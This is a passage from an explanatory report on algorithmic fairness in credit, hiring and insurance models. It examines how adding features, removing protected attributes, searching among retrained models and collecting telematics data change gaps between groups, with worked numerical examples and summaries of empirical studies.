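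A firm that maximises overall accuracy would choose differently, because the larger group contributes more to the total. It could choose features that predict perfectly for the majority but are useless for predicting outcomes in the minority. In tests on simulated data, criminal records and hospital records, fairAUC produced much smaller gaps than this approach, with a fairly small loss of overall accuracy. fairAUC also predicted better than a procedure that minimised the gap at each step, because that procedure does not favour features that improve prediction for either group. A smaller gap in AUC does not guarantee similar approval rates, because those also depend on the cutoff.

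### When information costs money

A profit-maximising firm stops collecting information when the next item costs more than it would earn. Fong and colleagues found that buying every feature from one data vendor would cost more than $15,000 per 1,000 people. Such costs can lead a firm to learn less about one group even if every feature is equally informative about both groups.

In the example of the employer with noisy tests, average skill is 60 in A and 50 in B. Suppose the employer's profit from each hire is that person's skill minus 60. Without testing, it expects to break even on each hire from A and lose 10 on each hire from B. The table shows how much each further test adds to expected profit per applicant.

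| Test | Added profit, group A | Added profit, group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A test has value only if it might change the decision, and that is less likely for an applicant from B. If each test costs 0.3, the employer gives two tests to everyone in A and none to anyone in B. It hires nobody from B, although 16% of the group have skill above 60. If each test costs 0.1, the employer gives four tests to everyone in A and two to everyone in B.

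A more lenient employer does the reverse. If the break-even skill were 50 and tests cost 0.3, it would test applicants from B twice and hire everyone from A without testing. Reich calls a selective market "cherry-picking" and a lenient one "lemon-dropping". Costly information harms able people in the lower group most when opportunities are scarce. An attribute-blind firm could produce the same pattern by using a cheap first feature, such as a postcode, to decide whom to investigate further.

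Cheaper data helps the lower group in a selective market by making its members worth assessing. But a firm has no reason to collect the data that would narrow a gap most unless that data also earns the firm at least as much as it costs.

### The conditions together

The table lists the conditions from this section and the two main ones from earlier, which are screening off and the proxy effect in the two-factor formula. "Lower group" means the group with the lower average outcome.

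| Condition | Measure affected | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|
| The features come to screen off group membership | Reliance on group membership | Falls to zero |
| The features come to screen off group membership | Calibration within groups | Becomes exact for an accurate model |
| A feature reveals group, and group still predicts the outcome | Outcome gap in an attribute-blind model | Can widen |
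| Firms underrate one of two equally skilled groups and overrate the other, and the other three conditions hold | Outcome gap in pay | Narrows |
| Firms underrate both groups, or overrate both | Outcome gap in pay | Can narrow or widen |
| New information changes which tasks workers get | Outcome gap in pay | Can narrow or widen |
| Information about two equally skilled groups becomes nearly complete | Outcome gap in pay | Narrows |
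| The cutoff is above the lower group's average, and the firm learns more about that group alone | Outcome gap in acceptance | Narrows |
| The cutoff is below the lower group's average, and the firm learns more about that group alone | Outcome gap in acceptance | Widens |
| New features are more informative about the group with more errors | Error-rate gap | Usually narrows |
| New features are more informative about the group with fewer errors | Error-rate gap | Usually widens |
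| The firm has few training records for the group with more errors | Error-rate gap | Can widen |
| Information is costly and the firm is selective, so it learns more about the higher group | Error-rate gap in wrongful refusals | Usually widens |

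## What happens on test datasets when features are added?

Researchers have trained classifiers on smaller and larger sets of features and compared how fair the results are. The two studies that did this most directly reached opposite conclusions.

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that enlarging the feature set improved fairness by 38% on average and also raised accuracy. Larger training sets did not improve fairness, and could make it worse when the models had too few features. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' point that extra records can reduce variance, but only new features can reduce noise. If a lender knows only applicants' postcodes, a million more loan records would only give it a more precise estimate of the difference between districts.

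In 2026 Meng, Li and colleagues revisited the question, but removed the protected attributes from the models' inputs, which Zhang and Harman had not done. Their data included Adult (the 1994 census records), COMPAS (records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida) and a survey of medical spending, and their classifiers included decision trees. More features still improved performance but generally reduced fairness, according to a summary of their paper, *Less Is More*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

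### Competing with the protected attribute, or carrying it

The two studies may differ because the effect of adding features depends on whether the model already has race as an input. A model that has race would rely on it less as the new features improve, while a model without race would use them as proxies for it.

In the savings example, adding the same feature can narrow or widen the outcome gap. Adding savings cuts the gap from 100 points to 40 for a lender that already uses group membership, but raises it from 0 to 40 for one that knows only income. Zhang and Harman could therefore be right about models that start with the protected attribute, and Meng and colleagues could be right about models that start without it.

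But the example supports only half of the explanation. The gap rose for the blind lender even though savings were not a proxy for group membership and the proxy effect in the two-factor formula was zero. A blind model with no features gives everyone the same prediction, so its outcome gap and error-rate gap both start at zero and can only rise. Any useful feature that one group has more often is likely to raise them, whether or not it works by revealing group membership. So if fairness falls as features are added, that is weak evidence that the model has reconstructed the protected attribute.

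### The same features, measured differently

The result also depends on the measure. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) adds together two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration and imbalance. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual outcomes among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, and is closely related to the error-rate gap. Both are sums that give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include plenty of people from each group.

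Suppose that the scores are correct for the population as a whole, so that 80% of all the people with a score of 0.8 repay. Elzayn and Goldin prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)].

The bracketed term is A's share of the people who would repay minus its share of those who would default. It depends on the applicants, not the model, so a more accurate model must have a smaller total. In the savings example, the term is 0.56 − 0.25, or about 0.31.

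| Features | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Income and group | 0.150 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Income and savings | 0.108 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Adding savings reduces the total whichever model the lender starts with. For the blind lender, it removes all the miscalibration but creates imbalance. A researcher who measured only calibration would report that adding savings made this lender's model fairer, while one who measured only errors would report that it made the model less fair.

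Elzayn and Goldin then added features one at a time to four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. They used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (loan applicants) and records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and left out the protected attribute each time. The total fell fairly steadily as features were added, but the mix of miscalibration and imbalance shifted, and sometimes one of them changed sign. The identity practically guarantees that the total falls, so the shifting mix is more informative. The sign changes also mean that unfairness to one group can cancel out unfairness to the other in the total.

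The total fell without the protected attribute, which partly contradicts the idea that extra features make blind models less fair. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model summaries of case notes and up to ten other features, in order of importance. Fairness did not reliably improve with more features, and the gaps were sometimes slightly smaller with the single most important feature than with the longer lists.

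### Keeping a tenth of the features

Meng and colleagues also designed a method, HEFR, for choosing a small set of features. It gives each feature a score:

performance importance − α × fairness importance,

where α sets how much fairness counts. The method uses these scores to eliminate features step by step, and checks the shorter lists early on a subset of the data. The goal is the smallest set that performs about as well as the full set and is about as fair. OwnYourAI reports that roughly 10% of the features was enough, and that the method still worked with a tenth of the training data.

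Most features in these datasets therefore add little. COMPAS has 399 features, excluding the protected attributes, largely because each type of criminal charge gets its own column. A firm that used HEFR in this way would save the cost of collecting most of its features, but its gap would be roughly the same as with the full set.

Adding features only to improve accuracy may not close a gap between groups either. On the COMPAS dataset, Fong and colleagues found that a gap in AUC between defendants under 25 and older defendants remained after ten rounds of adding features this way.

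*Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) suggests that firms trying to reduce bias should collect more features, not just more records, but avoid features correlated with protected attributes. Avoiding such features would have excluded wealth in the postcode example, even though adding wealth ended the proxy effect.

### Taking the protected attribute out

A more direct test of whether features screen off group membership is to train one model with the protected attribute and one without it. If the other features screen it off, the two models should make nearly the same decisions. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) ran this test in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets. Two were American census datasets with more than a million people each, where the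 models predicted who earned at least $50,000 and who had a job. The third covered 69,372 Swiss job-seekers, and the models predicted who would work for at least six of the next 24 months.

Removing the protected attribute cut the outcome gap by 15% to 80%, depending on the data, model and attribute. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1%, and sometimes it rose. For race in the census data, the gap shrank by around 20% with almost no loss of accuracy. The protected attribute therefore still had a large influence in these models, which had 9 to 28 other features, and adding more features could reduce that influence. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019) compared models on five smaller datasets and also found that those without the protected attribute were generally fairer, but somewhat less accurate.

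Logistic regression can exaggerate a difference between groups. It adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), so group membership shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If that amount is 0.75, someone whose probability would be 90% in one group gets 95% in the other, a difference of 5 points, but someone at 50% moves to 68%, a difference of 18 points. If the cut-off is 50%, a modest adjustment for group can change the decision for many people near the cut-off.

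Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with New York census data, using only education and sex to predict who earns at least $50,000. The aware logistic model required men to have an associate's degree and women to have a master's. Near the cut-off, it overestimated men's chances of a high income and underestimated women's.

| Model | Men classed as high earners | Women classed as high earners | Accuracy |
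|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees with sex | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Boosted trees do not have to apply the same adjustment to everybody, and their gap was about 9 points smaller than the gap for the logistic model that used sex. It was still much larger than the gap when sex was left out, so the form of the model explains only part of the effect. The cut-off can also magnify a difference, as it did for the lender that used income and group.

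Logistic regression was not always worse than boosted trees. In the census employment data, the largest reduction from removing sex, about 80%, came with boosted trees.

Höltgen and Oliver connect these results to a model designed for Austria's employment service, which planned to offer expensive training only to job-seekers with middling prospects. The model lowered women's scores, and lowered them again for care responsibilities, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst prospects, which would not have been eligible for the training. Its defenders said it reflected people's real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, the service had not put the model into use by 2025.

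Höltgen and Oliver did not have access to the Austrian data, so they approximated the scheme with the Swiss records. Boosted trees that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697. Even if women's average prospects really were worse, a model could be almost as accurate with a smaller gap.

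### Equally profitable models with different gaps

A protected attribute can add almost nothing to accuracy and still greatly change the outcome gap, because decisions about people near the cut-off have little effect on the firm's profit. Suppose again that a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, and that a tenth of its applicants have a 76% chance of repaying. They are just above the profit threshold of 75%, so the lender expects to earn only 0.04 from each of them. Refusing them all would cost it 0.004 per applicant, averaged over all applicants. If they all belonged to group B, and B made up half of all applicants, B's approval rate would fall by 20 percentage points.

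Model multiplicity is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions. Höltgen and Oliver prove a limit on how different the decisions can be. For a given loss of accuracy, changing the decisions for people whose probabilities are closest to 50% first changes the most decisions. The change in the outcome gap can't exceed the share of decisions changed divided by the smaller group's share of the population. In the lending example, that limit is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percentage points.

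Maximising profit therefore need not determine the gap. If two models earn almost the same profit, the random numbers used in training may decide which one is chosen. Extra features that move people's scores away from the cut-off should make the gap vary less between such models.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

Where disparate-impact law still applies, a plaintiff could point to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap as a less discriminatory alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) say in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that we must be able to reasonably project that such a model will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller outcome gap. Good results on existing data are not enough, because someone could write a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, along with everyone who has applied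 since. That rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it.

They also work out when a rule with no gap could serve the firm equally well. They measure a rule's usefulness to the firm as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves. An alternative with no gap exists if, and only if, the original rule scores no higher than

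U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ higher than b₂.

In the savings example, λ is 0.75 and U* is 0.875, which corresponds to a profit of 1,400. A lender that knew who would repay could earn 1,600, then equalise approval rates by refusing 200 good borrowers in A. The savings model earns only 1,120, so by the theorem a rule with no gap could match it. But that rule depends on knowing who will repay. Among rules that use only income and savings, every one with a smaller gap earns less. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives in their theorem may not be available in practice. The theorem can refute a claim that no fairer rule could exist, but it does not show how to build one.

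Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. But they also show that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently get very close to the best answer.

In their experiments, they retrained a model up to 100 times, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random seeds, and chose the version with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. They then compared that version with the average of the retrained models on new data. The table shows the results on Adult, where the models predicted who had a high income.

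| Model | What varied | Change in outcome gap | Change in usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful, while logistic regression became fairer but less useful. German Credit is much smaller and had little initial disparity, and no search significantly reduced it.

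In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) retrained about four million models on Adult, newer census data and mortgage records. Among models of the same type trained on the same data, the outcome gap often varied by about 20% from highest to lowest, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

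A firm can't expect to gain all of that spread, because it can measure each model's gap only on a limited sample. In earlier experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the decision tree chosen from 100 had the smallest gap on new data 73% of the time on Adult, but only 1% of the time on German Credit.

The returns also diminish quickly. After about 60 models, Hays and colleagues found that each further model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. They designed a rule for when to stop. After each model, the firm multiplies an upper limit on the chance that another would do better by an upper limit on the likely improvement. It stops when the result is too small to justify the cost of training another model. Training cost them about $0.00004 per model, so in their setting expense would not have been a good reason to skip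 the search.

If retraining with the same features can change the gap this much, a comparison between one model with ten features and another with twenty may mostly reflect chance. A convincing experiment would retrain each version many times and compare the average gaps.

### How close are these tests to lending?

Hays and colleagues drew samples of 3,000 records, whereas credit models typically use hundreds of thousands or millions, with tens to thousands of features. They expect larger samples to produce less variation between retrained models and smaller gains from searching among them, so models trained on commercial credit data are a better guide to the size of these effects. Many of the other datasets do not concern credit. Adult records income and COMPAS records reoffending, and neither includes prices or profits.

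Most of the experiments also measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A 50% cut-off maximises a lender's profit only if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs nine times as much, the cut-off rises to 90%, and the group adjustment that moved someone from 50% to 68% would move someone at 90% only to 95%. Logistic regression might therefore exaggerate group differences less for such a lender, although the effect also depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. The Swiss version of the Austrian scheme used a 25% cut-off, and removing gender still narrowed the gap.

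The outcome gap also isn't adjusted for real differences in the outcome. In the national census data, men were 15 percentage points more likely than women to earn at least $50,000, so a model that predicted every income correctly would have a 15-point gap. It would look less fair by this measure than a model whose mistakes brought the two predicted rates together.

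## What do the models of lenders and insurers show?

Few of the test datasets resembled the data that a real lender's model uses, but the platform that Coots and colleagues audited gave them its loans, prices, repayments and every input to its risk model. Their main dataset contains 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced each loan without human involvement and did not use race or sex.

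### Returns on 79,000 loans

To apply Becker's test, Coots and colleagues added up the money paid out to each group and received back from it each month, then calculated an annual internal rate of return. A lender that pays out $100 and gets back $108 a year later has earned 8%. Defaults reduce the return, but a riskier group can be as profitable as a safer one if it pays enough extra interest.

| Borrowers | Average APR (yearly cost of the loan) | Share who defaulted | Lender's annual return |
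|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers on average, but not enough to cover their higher default rate. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same. By Becker's test, the platform was lenient towards Black borrowers and men relative to their risk, and hard on women. Someone who looked only at the price gap would have concluded that Black borrowers were the ones treated badly.

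Loans to Black borrowers and men were the least profitable, and the platform's caution about risk doesn't explain why. It set higher profit targets for riskier loans, and its targets for these groups were among the highest, so their loans should have been more profitable. Shopping around doesn't seem to explain it either. Even if these groups are more likely to compare offers and accept only good ones, they were still the least profitable when Coots and colleagues estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

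The loans were also outstanding during the pandemic, which no lender could have accounted for when pricing them in 2019. If the pandemic hurt Black borrowers' incomes more than other borrowers', it could explain part of the gap in returns. The test covers only people who received loans, so a lender that rejected Black applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly would pass it.

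### What the inputs missed

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute "blind" model on the same inputs. They then trained an attribute-aware model that also used estimates of each person's race and sex. The blind model had an AUC of 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models gave the defaulter the higher risk in about two-thirds of pairs containing one defaulter and one person who repaid.

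Including race and sex improved the model's calibration, even though they look redundant on that evidence. The blind model clearly understated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overstated women's, while the aware model was well calibrated for every group. The platform's own model probably made the same mistakes as the blind one, since among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

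AUC barely reflects errors of this kind because it depends only on how a model ranks people. Adding race mostly moves a whole group up or down together, which leaves the order within the group unchanged. The ranking can improve only in pairs of one Black borrower and one borrower from another group. These make up about a fifth of all pairs, and few are close enough for the order to change. Comparing the AUC of models with and without race can therefore miss an error that affects the price of nearly every loan to one group.

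The two-factor formula helps to show where the error comes from. For a member of group B with features x, a blind model overstates the chance of repayment by

p(x) − p(x, B) = P(A | x) × [p(x, A) − p(x, B)].

In the postcode example, this gives an error of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for members of B in the north and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for those in the south. The error disappears if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the features are known. It also disappears if the features reveal group membership perfectly, because P(A | x) is then zero for everyone in B. The platform's model understated Black borrowers' risk, so race still helped predict default once the model's inputs were known, and those inputs didn't fully reveal race.

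Both views therefore need qualifying. With a large set of proprietary inputs and a flexible model, the lender had little to gain from knowing a borrower's race, although race was still relevant to prediction. Black borrowers received about a tenth of the money lent, so even if the lender had raised its return on their loans from 7.7% to 8.5% without losing any customers, its return on all its lending would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

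The model also failed to infer race accurately, which benefited Black borrowers. A blind model that could infer race perfectly would have made the same predictions as the aware model. Coots and colleagues estimate that switching to the aware model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by just over 3 percentage points and add 0.8 points to their average interest rate. It would raise the approval rate for women by about 1.5 points. American law forbids the switch, so the blind model's errors continue to help Black applicants and harm women.

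The audit does not show whether proxies caused any of the difference in interest rates between Black and white borrowers. Some inputs could have partly revealed race and raised Black borrowers' rates, even though the model as a whole set those rates too low for their risk. An auditor could check this by using the aware model to calculate the neutral prediction and comparing it with the blind prediction.

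The results also depend on estimates of who was Black. Lenders are not allowed to ask applicants for most non-mortgage loans about their race, so the platform estimated it from names and addresses, using a method that regulators also use. It estimated sex from first names. It had no estimate of race for 15% of borrowers. Errors in such estimates usually make differences between groups look smaller, so the true gap in returns may be larger. But addresses are also related to the local economy, so the aware model may have learned partly about neighbourhoods.

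The cause of the miscalibration is uncertain. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with similar finances may differ in whether friends or relatives can help them through a bad month, and none of the permitted inputs record this. The pattern is probably not limited to one platform, since they also cite research that found similar errors in ordinary credit scores, which understated risk for Black borrowers and, among subprime borrowers, overstated it for women.

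### A more flexible model with the same features

Lenders often change the type of model when they add data, which makes the effect of the data harder to isolate. A more flexible model adds no information about an applicant, but it can still change how groups compare.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on American mortgages. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the machine-learning models, where a gain means a lower predicted risk than under the traditional model.

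They considered two possible causes. The first is flexibility, meaning that the model fits the true relationship between the features and default more closely. The second is what they call triangulation, in which the model infers an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the remaining features.

A more flexible model can widen a gap even without triangulation. Suppose 900 people apply for loans, and their risk of default depends only on how many payments they missed last year. The risk is 2% for people who missed none, 4% for those who missed one and 12% for those who missed two. A simple model has to fit a straight line through these figures, while a flexible model can match them exactly.

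| Missed payments | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| One | 200 | 100 | 6% | 4% |
| Two | 100 | 200 | 11% | 12% |

The flexible model lowers the average predicted risk in A from 5.0% to 4.8% and raises it in B from 7.25% to 7.5%. If interest rates follow predicted risk, the price gap widens. In this example, group membership adds no information about risk once missed payments are known, so inferring who belongs to B would not improve the predictions. Group B is worse off because more of its members are at the end of the scale where the straight line had understated the risk.

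A researcher can tell the two causes apart in real data by giving race to the simple model. If the flexible model does better only because it has inferred race, the simple model should then do equally well. Fuster and colleagues attribute the increased disparity mainly to flexibility. In a summary on VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, they write that the split between the two causes depends on whether one adds race or flexibility first, but that the overall conclusion does not.

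This is evidence against the idea that modern credit models produce unequal results mainly by inferring race from other features. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding features, because the comparison is between types of model rather than sets of features. Mortgage files might also reveal less about race than the shopping or browsing data that worry critics most.

The effect also differed between prices and approvals. According to VoxEU, the unequal effects were strong in the interest rates that borrowers would pay, but machine learning helped disadvantaged groups to get mortgages. Both can happen together. In the invented example, a lender that accepts risks of up to 5% would approve only people with no missed payments under the straight-line model, but would also approve people with one missed payment under the flexible model. Approvals would double from 25% to 50% in B and from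 40% to 80% in A, so the gap between them would also double, from 15 to 30 percentage points.

### Credit files that say less about some people

A better model may help little when people's credit files contain little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They used credit records for 50 million people and inferred minority status from names and addresses.

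Rejected applicants never had a mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson tested the score on whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the next two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The difference in accuracy between groups could come from the model or from the data. A model trained mostly on white borrowers might fit other people badly, and one that cannot use race might miss patterns that differ between groups. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit files of 364,979 applicants. They trained a separate model for each group, and then tried giving both groups equal weight. Neither change had much effect on the difference in accuracy.

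This need not conflict with the lending audit, in which information about race corrected a clear error. Moving everyone in a group up or down by the same amount does not change the AUC within that group, so separate models could correct a group's average error and still rank its members no better. Blattner and Nelson also found that people in different groups with the same credit score defaulted at different rates, which is the same problem the employer who ignored group membership had. Their simulations show that noise can produce this pattern in a score with no built-in bias when the groups differ in their underlying risk.

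Most of the weakness came from the data. Scores were less accurate for people with few accounts, a short history, a past default or only one type of loan. For example, AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts and 0.85 among those with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. These kinds of differences explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy.

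The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. One possible explanation was that minority and low-income borrowers use payday lenders, whose loans often do not appear in ordinary credit files. Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models, but the gap did not shrink. They suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable. If so, extra records of past borrowing would not help much, because the cause of the default has not yet happened.

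Blattner and Nelson also estimated the value of better information. For this they needed the default risk of applicants near the cut-off, which they measured by comparing lending before and after American regulators examined whether banks were serving poorer neighbourhoods. Banks tend to lend more freely just before these examinations, and the extra loans show how often borderline applicants default. The rates were similar, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a tougher standard.

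Lenders in one model approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. If credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals. The same improvement in precision would raise the approval rate for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also find more people they should not have approved.

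Blattner and Nelson also simulated lending decisions based on the credit score alone, without information such as property details and the applicant's debts relative to income. The gap in mistaken refusals grew, so the other information that mortgage lenders already use seems to help disadvantaged applicants.

These estimates support the optimistic view about approvals more strongly than the lending audit does, but they describe the effect of better data on the groups that lenders understand least, and they assume that someone could produce that data. This is difficult partly because a refusal leaves a person with little credit history, which makes the next refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson argue that new scoring methods may not be enough, and that people may need more chances to build a credit record.

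### Adding bank-account data

Records of money going into and out of a bank account, which lenders call cash-flow data, could help with thin files, because many people with little borrowing history still have regular income and bills. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested this data in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* for FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology. The study received funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They linked credit files to bank-account records for people who opened credit accounts in 2018 and 2019, and predicted who would default within a year.

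They built models with and without the bank data, using both logistic regression and machine learning, so their results separate the effect of adding data from the effect of changing the type of model. The approval rates below are for a cautious lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 3%.

| Model | AUC | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
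| Logistic regression, credit file and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

The bank data made a small difference, and the type of model made a larger one. But the types of model also differed in the features they used, because the logistic models used a selected list while the machine-learning models could use almost everything in the files. When Zhao and Cochran removed the least useful features from the machine-learning models, predictions for new borrowers generally got worse, whereas about a tenth of the features was enough on test datasets.

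The machine-learning model with both kinds of data was the most accurate for every racial and income group, and it gave most groups their highest approval rates at most cut-offs. The extra data therefore didn't make predictions worse for any group, but the gap in accuracy between groups could still have widened, as the gap in approvals did in the missed-payments example.

The sample also shows how far credit history alone screens off race. The table gives default rates by credit history. A serious problem means a payment at least 60 days late or something worse, such as a bankruptcy.

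| Credit history | Black and Hispanic borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent serious problem | 9.52% | 9.56% |
| Older serious problem | 3.74% | 3.38% |
| No serious problem | 1.08% | 0.66% |
| All borrowers | 2.89% | 1.92% |

Among people with recent credit problems, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted at almost the same rate as white borrowers. Among people with clean records, they defaulted about 60% more often, although few people in either group defaulted. If white borrowers had had the same mix of credit histories as Black and Hispanic borrowers, their default rate would have been about 2.5%. Three broad categories of credit history therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the difference in default rates, while having an income above or below $51,000 accounts for only about a sixth.

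Most of the remaining difference is among people with clean records. Blattner and Nelson also found that scores were unusually poor at predicting default for minority borrowers with such records. A full credit file contains far more than three categories and would probably explain more of the difference. But these figures cover only people who obtained credit, and they might be different if they included people whom lenders refused.

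More accurate predictions did not always increase lending. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders might use, the bank data added fewer approvals and sometimes reduced them, but the models also approved fewer people who went on to default. That second reduction was especially large for people on low and moderate incomes. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's estimate that better scores would hardly raise approvals for low-income applicants, because lenders would discover bad risks as well as good ones. Whether turning down people who would default counts as a benefit depends partly on how much a default would harm them.

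The study probably understates the benefit of bank data, because its sample contained few people with thin credit files, who have the most to gain, and leaned towards people with good scores and higher incomes. Bank data may also matter more in business lending. In FinRegLab's (2025) analysis of more than 38,000 small-business loans, bank data was particularly helpful for assessing young firms and owners who were short of money.

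The simulations of approvals assume that every repaid loan earns the same and every default costs the same. Zhao and Cochran point out that real lenders may choose models differently. A credit-card company that earns most of its money from people who carry a balance could prefer a model that ranks those customers well, even if another model is more accurate across all applicants. A profit-maximising firm will therefore not always use extra data to improve predictions where they are weakest.

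### Measuring how people drive

Young men have more car accidents than young women, and insurers used to charge them more for that reason. European Union law has prevented insurers from setting different prices for men and women since the end of 2012. Insurers can now use telematics, a device in the car that records how far, when and how fast a person drives. If a driver's sex doesn't help predict accidents once an insurer has these records, the insurer has no reason to want to know it.

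Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, studied 8,198 drivers under 30 who bought a telematics policy from a large Spanish insurer in 2009. GPS devices recorded their driving until the end of 2011. The men drove an average of 34 kilometres a day and the women 28. The men also did a larger share of their driving at night (8.4% against 6.1%) and above the speed limit (9.1% against 7.1%).

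The study modelled the time T until a driver's first at-fault accident as

ln T = Xβ + σw,

where X is the driver's features, β is the weight on each feature, and σw is random variation. A weight of −0.1, for example, means that an increase of one unit in a feature shortens the expected time by about 10%. The method can also use drivers who had no accident before the records ended, since it is informative that they lasted at least that long.

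Ayuso and colleagues first included in their model sex, driving experience, the age of the car, and the shares of driving done in towns, at night and above the speed limit. Men still had accidents significantly sooner than women. When they added the average distance driven per day, the effect of sex was no longer statistically significant, and the model fitted the data better.

The insurer already had three measures of how people drove, including speeding, but these had not made sex redundant. Adding distance did, because it measured something the others had missed. The men drove 21% further per day, so they would be expected to have more accidents even if each kilometre were equally risky for both sexes. Adding more measures of speeding instead might not have made sex redundant.

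This is the clearest case in which a new feature had the effect that the optimistic argument predicts. Among young Belgian drivers, too, sex no longer helped to predict claims once telematics data were included. But car insurance is a favourable case, because an insurer can directly measure one of the main reasons men and women differ in how many accidents they have. A lender has no equivalent device to record who will lose a job next year or whose family could cover a missed payment.

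The Spanish result also has limits. An effect may exist even if its estimate is not statistically significant. When Ayuso and colleagues fitted separate models for men and women, speeding was associated with earlier accidents only among men, and night driving only among women. If those differences are real, a man and a woman with identical driving records could still have different risks. But some of the differences may be due to chance, since each model used only about half of the drivers.

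The insurer recorded only the main driver's sex, so a brother or sister who borrowed the car would have made the comparison between men and women less accurate. The drivers had also chosen a policy that tracked them when few people had one, so they might have differed from other young drivers. The study looked at when accidents happened but not at what they cost, and an insurer's profit depends on both.

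Even if telematics makes sex irrelevant to the prediction, men and women may still pay different prices. Ayuso and colleagues sorted drivers into four risk groups by how far they drove and how much of that driving was at night, in towns or above the speed limit. They put 86% of men and 74% of women in the group that would probably get no discount.

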